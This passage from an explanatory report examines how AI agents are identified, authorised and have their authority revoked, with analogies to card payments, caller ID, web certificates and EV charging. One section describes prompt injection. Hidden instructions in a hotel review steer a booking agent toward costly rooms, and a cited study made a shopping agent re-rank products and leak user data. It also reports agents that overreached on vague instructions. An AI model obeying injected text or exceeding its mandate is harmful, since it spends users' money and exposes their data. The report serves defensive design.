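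Their verifier stores each number for a limited time and also rejects any mandate older than that. Otherwise an attacker could wait until the number was deleted and then send the mandate again. A 60-second limit suits a closed mandate, which the assistant signs when it finds a room, but not an open one, which may have to last all day.

A verifier must look up a number and record it in one indivisible step, as with the shared budget counter, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. If a payment company runs several verifiers, they all need the same up-to-date list. The system must also define what counts as a use. If a verifier marks a mandate as used and the payment then fails, the guest has no room and the assistant can't try again with the same mandate. *ActWithin* notes that AP2 counts approvals and presentations, which a system would still have to match to payments that settle.

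### When the right agent makes the wrong request

Suppose the assistant holds its own key, names the hotel in every signature and never reuses a mandate. It then reads a hotel review that contains hidden instructions to book the most expensive room. If the guest's limit is €300 and the hotel has a room for €299, the assistant can sign a valid mandate for it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop an agent that an attacker has manipulated in this way.

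The Plug and Charge relay has a technical fix because the real station can compare its own identifier with the one the car signed. The hotel can't make a similar check here because the signed booking names the right guest, assistant, hotel and price, and the hotel doesn't know that the guest would have preferred the €120 room. It could detect the problem only if the guest had signed a limit that the booking broke.

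*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this weakness by attacking a shopping agent built on AP2. Prompt injection could change how the agent ranked products and make it reveal private information about the user. The mandates still worked as designed. AP2's signatures protect the data in a mandate, but they can't guarantee that the information behind it was trustworthy. The test covered only one agent, so it can't show how often such attacks would succeed against others.

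User approval is only a partial defense. In the version of AP2 that *Whispers of Wealth* describes, the user approves each step. A trusted screen can show the correct hotel and price, but if the attacker has pushed the better hotels off the assistant's list, the user approves a poor choice without knowing about the alternatives.

An agent can also take the wrong action when no attacker is involved. In the software-maintenance tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that acted on vague instructions changed the wrong thing or went too far in more than half of the runs. Every request from such an agent would carry the right key and the right user's name. Narrow limits and approval of unusual purchases reduce the damage with or without an attacker, because they don't depend on knowing why the agent made the request.

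### Signed phone calls

Phone companies have tried to fight fraud with authentication on a large scale. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating caller ID, the company where a call starts signs the caller's number, the number called and the time, which makes the signature hard to reuse for another call. The company also gives the call one of three grades. A means it knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. C means it knows neither and has only passed the call into the network.

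Even an accurate A doesn't indicate the purpose of the call. A fraudster can rent a number, use it legitimately and get the top grade. The grade can also be wrong. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to the US Federal Communications Commission, which also fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

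Signing may still have helped. Large American phone companies had to adopt it by June 30, 2021, and the Federal Trade Commission reported that complaints about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. But during those years regulators also acted against companies that carried illegal calls, and phone companies blocked more calls, so it's unclear how much of the drop, if any, was due to signing. The complaints were also about all unwanted calls, not specifically fraudulent calls with a valid signature.

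## Withdrawing an agent's authority

Suppose a guest notices at 4 p.m. that the booking assistant has followed instructions hidden in a hotel review and is reserving expensive rooms. Putting this right can take four separate acts:

| Act | Who can do it | What may continue afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | Its issuer | The assistant asks for a new token, because it still has the guest's permission |
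| Ending the delegation | The guest, through the authorization server | Tokens that the server issued earlier still work |
| Stopping the running agent | The agent operator | A thief or a sub-agent elsewhere keeps using a copied token |
| Undoing what the agent did | The hotel, or whoever else acted on the request | Nonrefundable charges stand, and disclosed data stays disclosed |

The kill-switch address in Sharif's certificate draft serves only the third act. Revocation can make the fourth harder, because an assistant that has lost its access can't cancel the rooms it booked. The guest or the operator needs a separate credential to cancel them.

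### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the moment the last relying party stops accepting it. Suppose a thief has copied the assistant's token and uses it ten times a minute at a hotel that checks only the token's signature and expiry time. If the guest decides to revoke a 60-minute token just after the server issues it, the thief can still carry out up to 600 actions. With a 5-minute token, the limit is 50. If the decision comes at a random point in the token's life, the averages are 300 and 25.

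If the hotel also checks for revocation, the thief can use the token until it expires or the hotel learns of the revocation, whichever comes first. Let *r* be the number of actions per minute, *L* the minutes left before expiry, and *D* the delay in minutes before the hotel learns. The thief gets at most *r* × min(*L*, *D*) actions, so a two-minute delay cuts the maximum from 600 to 20. When several services accept the same token, the last one to learn of the revocation determines how long the thief can use it.

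Short-lived access tokens often come with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who has the refresh token can keep getting new 5-minute tokens until the authorization server refuses. The 5-minute window also excludes the time before anyone notices the theft, which can be much longer.

### Lists, status checks, short lifetimes and pushed signals

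A certification authority can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. The hotel downloads the file from time to time and looks up each certificate in its own copy. The hotel can also ask the authority about a single certificate when it needs to, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Looking up a reference token at the authorization server works much like an OCSP check.

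Another method is to issue credentials that expire within minutes or days. The agent has to keep requesting new ones, and the issuer ends its access by refusing the next request. Finally, the issuer can push a signed message to relying parties as soon as it revokes a credential.

| Method | Delay | Privacy cost | If the server is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the issuer publishes a new list and the hotel downloads it | Very low, because the hotel downloads the whole list | The hotel relies on its old copy |
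| Online status check | Seconds, if the server's records are current | The issuer learns which hotel the assistant is dealing with, and when | The hotel must accept or refuse without an answer |
| Short lifetime | Until the credential expires | The issuer sees renewals, but not where the assistant uses the credential | Credentials work until they expire, and then honest agents lose access too |
| Pushed signal | Seconds, if the message gets through | The issuer needs to know which services accept the credential | The hotel keeps accepting the credential and may not know that it missed a message |

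Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines two ways to proceed when a browser gets no answer about whether a certificate has been revoked. With "hard fail", the browser treats the certificate as invalid, and with "soft fail", it treats it as valid. Soft fail offers little protection from an attacker who controls the connection, because the attacker can block the status request. But if the hotel used hard fail for everything, an outage at the status server would stop all agent bookings. The hotel could use soft fail for room searches and hard fail for payments.

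### Why the web moved to shorter certificates

Browsers generally chose soft fail. Around the release of Firefox 41 in 2015, Mozilla reported that online checks timed out about 15% of the time and took about 350 milliseconds even when they succeeded. The checks also revealed people's browsing, because an authority that receives an OCSP request learns which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Browsers typically sent these requests unencrypted, so others on the network could learn it too.

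Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certification authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, and now publishes only revocation lists. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

Revocation lists are difficult to use because they are so large. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the authorities' full lists at 300 MB in total. Chrome gets only about 35,000 revocations, roughly 1% of the four million in force. Firefox now uses a compressed list of every revoked certificate in the web's public certificate logs. It downloads about 300 kB a day and updates the list every 12 hours. Mozilla includes them all because about half of revocations have no stated reason, so a browser can't reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

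The industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, voted for this in April 2025. Of the 30 authorities that took part, 25 voted in favor and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favor. Scott Helme, a security researcher, gives the schedule:

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
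|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation depends on several parties who often act late or not at all, whereas software enforces expiry dates very reliably. A shorter certificate lifetime also limits the effect of errors that nobody reports, such as a certificate that still names the former owner of a domain.

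Some certificates already expire much sooner. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that any Let's Encrypt customer can request one that lasts 160 hours. These six-day certificates don't include an address for checking revocation, according to ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt. In July 2026, however, the vast majority of the certificates Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days.

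Even these lifetimes are long for an agent. An agent that takes ten actions a minute can take 96,000 in 160 hours and 676,800 in 47 days. A certificate that only identifies an agent can last for days, but permission to book or pay needs to expire within minutes or be checked at each use.

### The DigiCert revocations of July 2024

Fast revocation is useful only if honest holders can replace their credentials equally fast. In July 2024, many customers of DigiCert, a commercial certification authority, could not replace theirs that quickly.

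Before DigiCert issues a certificate for a website, it checks that the applicant controls the domain. In one method, the applicant adds a record with a random value to the domain's public settings. In some cases the value needed an underscore in front so that it could never match a real domain name, but DigiCert's system had left the underscore out. DigiCert (2024) considered the chance of a match practically negligible. But DigiCert had to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, without exception, because any fault in this check counts as serious under industry rules.

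There were 83,267 such certificates, belonging to about 6,800 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. According to DigiCert's incident report (Rowley, 2024), the company notified customers by email and phone, but many didn't see the notice in time, and some took the email for a phishing attempt. One customer obtained a court order that temporarily barred revocation. Others ran critical infrastructure and said they couldn't replace their certificates without interrupting service.

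The team that decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts replied that it had no power to grant exceptions, and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. DigiCert couldn't separate the urgent cases from the ordinary ones quickly enough, so it postponed the deadline for everyone and finished revoking the certificates after five days. It attributed the delay mainly to customers' lack of automation, although some customers with automated systems also missed the 24-hour deadline. One commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterward. That would have met the deadline but caused the outages customers feared.

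Nobody had stolen a key, so the delay probably did little harm, but after a theft it would have given the thieves four more days to use the key. An agent operator whose thousand assistants share one certificate would face the same choice between leaving a bad credential in use and cutting off every customer, unless the assistants can collect replacements automatically.

### Cards and charging stations

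A card issuer can block a card by changing its own records, without telling anyone else. It then declines the next payment that reaches it, so the card stops working almost immediately for payments that the issuer checks online. A terminal that approves payments offline can still accept the card.

A charging provider can also refuse a contract at once if the station asks it for approval, but some stations have poor connections and rely on stored data. DigiCert's certificate policy for charging (2026) requires the online status service to show a revocation within one hour and the revocation lists to show it within 24 hours. A relying party that can't get online may keep using a stored list for up to seven days. If a station downloads the old list just before the new one comes out and then loses its connection, it could accept a revoked certificate for about eight days. The policy recommends,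 but doesn't require, that relying parties check for revocation. It also doesn't allow temporary suspension, even while a suspicious certificate is under investigation.

Eight days with a stale permission matter less for a car than for an agent. The car has to drive to a station and stay plugged in, which limits how much electricity a thief can take. An agent can use the permission at many sites within seconds.

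### Sub-agents, shared agents and unfinished work

Withdrawing one agent's authority should also withdraw any authority it has passed on, which is called cascading revocation. Suppose the guest authorizes the assistant, the assistant authorizes a booking agent, and the booking agent authorizes a payment agent. If the guest ends the first delegation, the other two should end with it. OAuth token exchange doesn't do this automatically, and with a chain of signed blocks, the hotel has to check whether each step has been revoked.

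Revocation is more complicated when agents are shared. Suppose the payment agent also works for the guest's train assistant. If revoking the booking assistant shut the payment agent down completely, the guest's train ticket purchases would fail too. VERA, a design covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treats delegations as links in a graph and keeps a shared agent's access as long as an independent path of valid delegations still leads to it.

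When one delegation path to an agent is withdrawn, the agent should keep only the authority it receives through its remaining valid paths. A path permits only what every link in it permits, and an agent's total scope is the union of the scopes of its valid paths. For example, if the booking path allowed a payment agent to spend €300 on hotels and the train path allowed €50 for tickets, withdrawing the booking path leaves the agent with only the €50 for tickets. Every valid path must start with the user. Otherwise, two sub-agents that had delegated to each other could keep each other authorized after the user had withdrawn authority from both.

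What to revoke also depends on the reason for revoking it. If an attacker has taken over the booking assistant, cutting its links is enough. If the payment agent itself is compromised, revocation has to remove every path to it, including the valid ones.

Work already under way is harder to stop. The assistant may have queued a booking at 3:55 that the hotel processes at 4:05, after the guest has withdrawn permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that checking only the original call misses such cases. A sub-agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and a stored copy of a document can remain readable after the right to read the original has ended. The hotel would need to check the permission again just before it confirms the room. If the booking went through before the guest withdrew permission, only a cancellation can reverse it.

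### A test with distributed tool gateways

Large agent systems often put gateways in front of their tools. A gateway checks each call and may store an agent's permissions so that it doesn't have to ask for them every time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied when such a system can safely report that a revocation is complete. They divide the process into six stages:

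| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

Their main experiment used 16 cloud servers, with eight gateways and two receivers. Each receiver passed revocations on to four of the gateways. An identity server sent both receivers a genuine revocation message. The researchers then made 225 tool calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry if a gateway allowed it. They counted the files and entries directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

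When everything worked, the gateways denied all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked only the second receiver's connection to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so the revocation looked complete up to C3. But its gateways allowed 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%), and all 112 took effect. After the researchers removed the block, the gateways denied every call again. They repeated this sequence 30 times, and 30 more times on a separate set of 16 servers, and got the same counts each time.

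The experiment's design determined the 49.78% figure in advance, because the researchers had assigned 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment shows what happens under one particular fault, and that the sender can't see it.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitor limited to the first four stages can avoid this problem. Two runs can have identical records up to C3, even though all the gateways receive the revocation in the first run and one gateway misses it in the second and lets a call through. A monitor with only those records must either report success for both runs, which is wrong about the second, or for neither, which makes it useless for the first. To distinguish them, a monitor needs evidence from the gateways and from the tools' actual effects.

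Another test used a live agent that could react to refusals. The researchers revoked its permission just after its first tool call, in ten tasks with two runs each. With normal delivery, the gateway denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the fault, it allowed all 344 later calls, and 145 of them changed files or data. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an agent that meets refusals may give up. The test also used only one model, which passed the benchmark's check in four of 60 runs.

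The standards that let an issuer push revocations also let a receiver poll for them, and both methods worked in the experiments. Polling wouldn't necessarily repair the fault, though, because once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, the sender no longer treats it as pending and a later poll doesn't return it. Liu and colleagues suggest that an operator could pause high-impact work until every gateway has confirmed the revocation.

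### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers copied data from companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for websites. They used OAuth tokens that Salesloft, Drift's owner, had stored so that the chatbot could reach customers' accounts at other services. The attackers had got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

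Google's threat researchers reconstructed the rest in Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, and Krebs on Security (2025) adds what Salesloft told its customers:

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Attackers begin copying customer data from Salesforce, a sales database service |
| 9 | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
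| 18 | Last known theft from Salesforce |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce; Salesloft reports a security issue but doesn't mention stolen tokens |
| 26 | Google publishes its findings |
| 28 | Google confirms the email theft, revokes those tokens, and advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |

A Google analyst said in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that the company knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

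Once the companies decided to revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, the revocation was fast because one service could cancel them all together. By then, the attackers had had at least ten days to use them. The email tokens remained valid for about 19 days after their first known misuse. The attackers had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Customers had to cancel those service by service, and the August 20 notice gave them little reason to start.

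Revoking the tokens didn't recover the stolen data, which the attackers searched for passwords and cloud access keys. Cascading revocation couldn't have disabled those credentials, because no delegation connected them to Drift. Each owner had to find and replace its own.

The attackers in this case used an ordinary script, and no AI agent misbehaved. But an agent operator that stores tokens for thousands of users is in the same position as Salesloft, because an intruder could steal all the tokens at once.

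### Root keys

An issuer can withdraw the credentials discussed so far, but a root authority has no issuer above it. The root can't reliably revoke itself with a signed list either, because a thief with its key could sign a different list. If the key is stolen or the authority commits misconduct, relying parties have to delete the root from their own software. A browser can do this in its next update, but removing the root from cars and payment terminals may take years.

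Tesla's root certificate for Plug and Charge is valid until August 21, 2063, so the company does not have to replace the root in cars already on the road. This is safe only if the signature method remains secure for more than 36 years. Card schemes instead give their EMV root keys scheduled expiry dates, so they have to supply terminals with new keys before the old ones expire.

The factoring records for RSA, the signature method in the earlier toy example, show how hard such predictions are. As of February 2020, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had factored had 250 digits, and that record stood for more than six years. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) records that Eric Lu factored one with 260 digits on September 3, 2026. That number has 862 bits, which John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* equates to a security level of about 74 bits, or roughly 2⁷⁴ steps for an attacker.

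An 896-bit number followed later that month. Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, remain far out of reach.

Tesla's root uses elliptic curves instead of RSA, so these records don't threaten it directly, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both. An attacker who calculates a root's private key leaves no trace of a break-in. The authority might not know it needs to revoke anything until forged certificates appear, so it has to retire the key while the key still seems safe.

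## Trust between operators with no contract

If 50 companies had to agree in pairs on whether to accept one another's agents, they would need 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 ÷ 2), compared with 50 enrolments if they all joined one shared system. A 51st company would have to sign 50 more agreements under the pairwise arrangement, but enrol only once in the shared system.

Enrolment can give a hotel a way to trace the assistant's certificate to a root it knows, and also a promise of payment. Card schemes provide both through a single membership, but Plug and Charge separates them. According to Driessen and Klapwijk (2022), in *Public Key Infrastructure for ISO 15118*, the choice of certificate system is independent of roaming agreements, which companies make directly or through a roaming hub. A station may therefore be able to check a contract certificate but have no agreement with the provider that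 issued it.

### Ways to share trust

Several root authorities usually exist before anyone tries to connect them. The main arrangements differ in who has to do the work when another one joins:

| Arrangement | How it works | What changes when another root authority joins |
|---|---|---|
| One root | Every operator enrols under the same root | Nothing, because the newcomer has to enrol under the existing root |
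| Mutual recognition | Relying parties store every root | Every relying party adds the new root |
| Cross-certification | Root authorities sign certificates for one another | The newcomer exchanges certificates with each existing root, and operators install them |
| Bridge | Each root exchanges certificates with one central authority | The newcomer and the bridge sign one certificate each |
| Trust list | A manager signs a list of accepted roots | The manager adds an entry, and every relying party installs the new list |
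| Central hub | Members rely on a central service to check or vouch for one another | The newcomer connects to the hub, and the hub updates its records |

A new operator that enrols under a root already in the arrangement causes much less work, because relying parties can already check its certificates.

A single root authority is the simplest design, but whoever runs it can set prices and terms for the whole market, and its failure affects everyone. Driessen and Klapwijk thought the charging industry was unlikely to settle on a single root. In 2022, four V2G root authorities were already aiming to operate in Europe.

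Mutual recognition avoids the monopoly but lets carmakers block a new root certificate, because it is useless until it is installed in cars. Station operators can get around this by joining every certificate system, but they then have to pay fees to each one and get a separate station certificate from it.

With cross-certification, *n* roots need *n*(*n* − 1) certificates, which is 6 for three roots and 20 for five. When roots are due for replacement, each of the five may have both an old and a new root certificate in use, and connecting all ten takes 90 cross-certificates. A bridge needs only two per root, but it adds two certificates to every path from one system to another.

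Trust lists are common in other industries. The PKI Consortium's *List of Trust Lists* includes lists from Visa and the Wi-Fi Alliance. For connected road vehicles, guidance from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee on transport systems, makes certificate providers responsible for updating, signing and distributing trust lists. Relying parties need the list manager's public key to check the list, so the manager needs a safe way to replace that key, such as signing the new key with the old one.

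### A valid certificate with no path to a known root

Suppose a station's certificate is valid but leads to root A, and the car holds only root B. Like a hotel that doesn't know the assistant's root, the car rejects it. Cross-certification supplies the missing link:

1. Root A sends its public key to root B.
2. Root B issues a certificate that contains A's name and public key but names B as the issuer.
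3. The station sends this cross-certificate to the car along with its own certificate and any intermediates.
4. The car checks the cross-certificate with B's key, takes A's key from it, and continues down to the station's certificate.

The certificates that A has already issued don't change, because A's key stays the same. This link works in only one direction, so A must also sign a certificate for B before a car that holds only root A can charge at stations under root B.

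Many failures happen at step 3. A station may hold several cross-certificates, and it has to choose the one that leads to a root stored in the car. If the car doesn't send the station a list of its roots, the station may send a correct chain that the car can't use. The car may also reject a chain for being longer than its software allows.

A path that works today can also disappear. The US Federal Bridge, which connects the certificate systems of government agencies and outside organizations, planned to start retiring one of its signing certificates on December 1, 2026. IdenTrust, a certification authority, warned its customers that the cross-certificate connecting its own root to the bridge would be retired too. The bridge has issued a replacement, but an organization that never installs it could lose its path to IdenTrust's certificates, even though nothing is wrong with them.

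### ElaadNL's charging pilots

ElaadNL, a research center run by the Dutch grid operators, tested cross-certification and trust lists with companies from six countries. For the cross-certification demonstration in July 2020, the partners built two certificate systems whose roots signed each other's certificates. They linked car and charging-station equipment, the station operator's management system, a mobility service provider, and a central hub that stored certificates. They then tried to set up connections and install charging contracts across the two systems.

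Some components worked without any changes, but others failed in ways that had little to do with cryptography:

- Some car-side software rejected a chain that included the extra certificate.
- Some stations couldn't choose the right chain until the car sent a list of its roots. ISO 15118-2 requires cars to send this list, but it doesn't specify how to identify each root, and not all TLS software supported the feature.
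- Some TLS software couldn't verify a chain if two certificates gave the parts of the same name in a different order.

The partners fixed these problems by configuring or changing the software. But they used test implementations, and Driessen and Klapwijk called for further research into how cars already on the market behave. The pilot therefore can't show how many drivers would run into these problems.

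Chain length also limits cross-certification, because a cross-certificate takes up one of the two intermediate levels that ISO 15118-2 allows. Driessen and Klapwijk give a hypothetical example in which ElaadNL's root and Hubject's root sign certificates for each other. A car with only Hubject's root could charge at a station with one intermediate below ElaadNL's root, but a car with only ElaadNL's root couldn't charge at an Ionity station with two intermediates below Hubject's root, because the chain would be too long.

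They recommend that each certificate system run a single intermediate authority directly below its root, and that other roots sign a cross-certificate for this intermediate. This keeps the chain within the limit and allows the root's private key to remain offline, but station operators can no longer run two levels of authority of their own, such as one for Europe and one for Germany.

During contract installation, the hub also had to return a signed contract to the car within five seconds, so it would need to sign the versions for different roots in advance.

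The trust-list demonstration followed in June 2021. The operator's management system sent a signed list to the station. When a car connected, the station gave it an address for downloading the list, and the car installed the roots in it. The method worked, but the car needed a TLS connection to get the list, and it couldn't set one up with a station whose root it didn't yet hold. A new root would therefore have to reach cars well before any station used it, perhaps three months ahead.

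Driessen and Klapwijk concluded that the list should go to carmakers instead. The carmaker would check the signature and send the individual roots to its cars over their mobile link. This requires no change to ISO 15118, but each car then relies on its maker to install every root on the list.

Storage was the main obstacle. Carmakers gave inconsistent answers about how many root certificates their cars could hold. Driessen and Klapwijk judged a trust list infeasible until cars could store more, and proposed space for at least 100 roots per car. At 800 bytes each, 100 certificates take up only 80 kB, so the limit probably has more to do with how carmakers designed this storage than with the price of memory.

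They concluded that cross-certification suits a market with about three certificate systems, and that a trust list suits one with more if cars have room to store it. Station operators do most of the work under cross-certification, while carmakers do most of it under a trust list. Neither pilot tested replacing or revoking a root certificate.

### The SAE trust list

North America has gone furthest with a trust list for charging. The EVPKI Consortium belongs to SAE ITC, an affiliate of the engineering standards body SAE International. According to EV Engineering & Infrastructure, a trust list was among the consortium's original goals. CharIN's North American branch has endorsed the consortium's approach. In *Universal Plug and Charge*, the US government's Joint Office of Energy and Transportation describes the intended result as automatic charging and payment with any car at any public station.

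McAllister (2025), writing for DigiCert, announced the launch of the system's production environment on May 22, 2025. In November, SAE ITC (2025) published a production list with six roots, run by DigiCert, Hubject, Irdeto, ISS, General Motors and Tesla. The roots were real, but the list was meant for the consortium to test whether they worked together. SAE ITC planned to move roots to a separate operational list during the first quarter of 2026 and then open the system to the whole industry.

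In February 2026, DigiCert issued a certificate policy for charging that covers the SAE requirements and both editions of ISO 15118. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in EV Charging* (Rodine, 2026), a May presentation from the US research laboratory Sandia, described an admission process open to any qualified certification authority. Rodine also suggested using the list for connections between stations and their operators' management systems, where each charging network now has to manage its own credentials.

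There appears to have been no later announcement that the operational list has opened, so its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Even if it has opened, cars and stations may not be using it. Carmakers would still have to install the roots, and the Dutch work had problems at that step.

### How agent systems share trust

Proposals for agents use the same few arrangements, often in combination:

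| Agent system | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keys on the operator's own domain, as in Web Bot Auth | No shared vetting beyond the domain name | Draft standard, with some early use |
| Directories run by payment schemes | Central hub | In use |
| Visa, Mastercard and Ant International's joint work | Not yet clear | Announced in September 2026 |
| Federation between company login systems | Agreements in pairs, or a trust list | In use for people, mostly drafts for agents |
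| Agent name services | Shared directory | Proposals and early implementations |
| Agent certificate hierarchies | One root, with mutual recognition between hierarchies | Drafts |
| Decentralized identifiers | No shared root required | Published standard, but agent systems are mostly prototypes |

Payment schemes have a head start because merchants already belong to them. A merchant can look up a Visa-approved agent's key in a directory instead of making an agreement with the agent's operator. New operators apply to Visa, and the merchant doesn't have to change anything. But an operator that also wants to work with Mastercard's system must meet separate requirements, and a merchant may have to support both systems.

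In September 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the two card schemes were working with Ant International, a payments company, to reduce this duplication. Their stated goal is to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards. The difficult part is vetting agents, which the industry calls "know your agent" after banks' "know your customer" checks. Under mutual recognition, each company would accept agents that the others had vetted, so the weakest vetting process would set the standard for all of them. A hub would instead use a single shared register. With either arrangement, an operator might need to enrol only once.

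Federation between login systems already lets an employee use a work account on a supplier's website. The supplier accepts a signed statement from the employer's login server, and an agent could carry a similar statement. The two companies usually have to exchange keys and settings beforehand, so this method again requires the 1,225 agreements. Groups of universities avoid these separate exchanges by publishing a signed file of every member's keys, which works as a trust list.

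An agent name service is a directory that turns an agent's name into its network address and public key, much as the domain name system turns a website's name into an address. The hotel could use it to look up which key belongs to "assistant 7 of operator X". Whether the hotel should then accept a booking depends on the checks made before the name was registered. If anyone can register, a listing offers little more assurance than a domain name.

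### A proposed certificate hierarchy for agents

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), a second draft by Sharif, who also wrote the agent certificate profile, sets out a hierarchy of certificate authorities. An offline root, valid for 10 to 20 years, signs certificates only for organizations. Each organization runs its own authority, valid for one to five years, which issues certificates to its agents. Agent certificates last an hour by default and can last as little as five minutes. Public logs record each one. Unlike the earlier profile, this draft has fields for the model's family and version.

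The root approves each organization but doesn't need to approve each agent, so an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent without contacting the root. Organizations under different roots exchange "trust bundles", sets of authority certificates that each side agrees to accept. This is a form of mutual recognition, and it has the old problem of deciding who must install which certificates whenever a new hierarchy appears.

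Every certificate also contains a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls over time unless the agent behaves well. If a hotel requires at least 60, an agent with a score of 62 that loses three points an hour would reach the minimum after 40 minutes. Sharif compares this to a credit score. But lenders get credit scores from independent companies, whereas the organization that runs an agent may also run the authority that puts the score in the agent's certificate. Without a common scoring method and an outside check, an agent with an 80 from one operator might be less trustworthy than an agent with a 60 from another.

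The draft is one person's proposal and was due to expire on October 10, 2026. Sharif cites a survey in which 16% of enterprises already issued certificates to AI agents. A certificate from a company's private authority works within that company, but an outside hotel has no reason to accept it.

### Decentralized identifiers

A decentralized identifier (DID) lets an operator create an identity for an agent without necessarily registering it with a central authority. One type, "did:web", points to keys on a website, so it still depends on the domain name system. Another, "did:key", is derived from the public key itself and doesn't depend on any outside party, but if someone steals the private key, the operator has to abandon the identifier too.

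Some designs solve this with pre-rotation, in which the operator publishes a hash of its next public key before it needs that key. In a toy version, the hash is the remainder after division by 97. The next key is 8,841, so the operator publishes 14. If a thief steals the current private key and tries to switch the identity to a new key, 5,120, verifiers reject the change because that key's hash is 76. The operator can still reveal 8,841 and keep the same identity. In practice the hash would be far too long for the thief to find another key that matches.

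Larsen and Moghaddam use this method in NostrAgent, where agents publish signed records through servers called relays. A relay can store and forward a record but can't forge one, and operators can move to other relays without registering again. In their example, a logistics company needs to replace an agent's compromised key without losing the agent's reputation or the permissions it has given to a sub-agent. They argue that existing systems make this difficult because they handle identity, permissions, reputation and payment separately.

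The drawback is that no single record shows everyone the same history. Relays don't synchronize, so a hotel that consults one relay could miss a revocation published on another. Someone who controls a key could also show conflicting records to different hotels. A design called KERI uses a network of witnesses to detect such conflicts, but someone has to run them. Agent registries on a blockchain give everyone the same record, but each change requires a fee.

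### Which design suits a hotel that knows neither party

The best argument for a shared hierarchy or trust list is that it lets the hotel accept an operator it has never heard of, because somebody the hotel already trusts has checked that operator. A decentralized identifier by itself can establish that the same key holder has come back, which helps with a returning assistant but not with a first booking. Anyone can also create a thousand new identities after misusing the old ones. NostrAgent is designed to prevent this by having agents vouch for one another and making each identity cost money, but an attacker who expects a large enough profit can pay.

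The hierarchy's drawback is the power it gives to whoever controls admission. Driessen and Klapwijk warn that drivers could be limited to the stations and providers in their carmaker's chosen system, and that newcomers could be excluded or offered unfavorable terms. An agent operator that competes with a company running the directory would face the same risk. This is the strongest argument for decentralized designs, which let an operator create identities, replace keys and pass on permissions even if every established platform refuses to deal with it.

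A hybrid is possible, because a DID can hold credentials from other organizations. The operator could keep control of its agent's identity and attach a statement from a bank or company registry that a real business is responsible for the agent. If the bank withdrew its statement, the operator could look for a replacement without changing the agent's identity. The hotel would still need its own trust list of banks and registries.

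## Who governs the root authorities

Whoever keeps the hotel's trust list decides which operators' agents can book there. If thousands of hotels use the same list, that decision can open or close a market. Five powers are at stake:

- admitting root authorities;
- writing the rules for issuing certificates;
- auditing the authorities;
- setting prices;
- removing a root.

Driessen and Klapwijk distinguish between owning, governing and operating a root. The owner holds the private key. The governing body decides who may join, on what terms, and what the audits must cover. The operator does the technical work, such as creating and distributing certificates. One company can do all three, but a hotel association could also set the rules for a root that a security company runs. The association could then shut out a competitor without holding the private key.

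### Four ways to divide the powers

Each card scheme governs its own root. It decides which banks may join, what they pay and when its root keys expire. EMVCo, which six card schemes jointly own, writes the common specifications, approves products that meet them, and reviews each year how long keys of a given length should stay in use. It doesn't admit banks or enforce scheme rules. Regulators limit the schemes' power. EU law caps the fee that a merchant's bank pays the cardholder's bank at 0.2% of the price for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards. It also requires schemes to keep their rule-making separate from payment processing.

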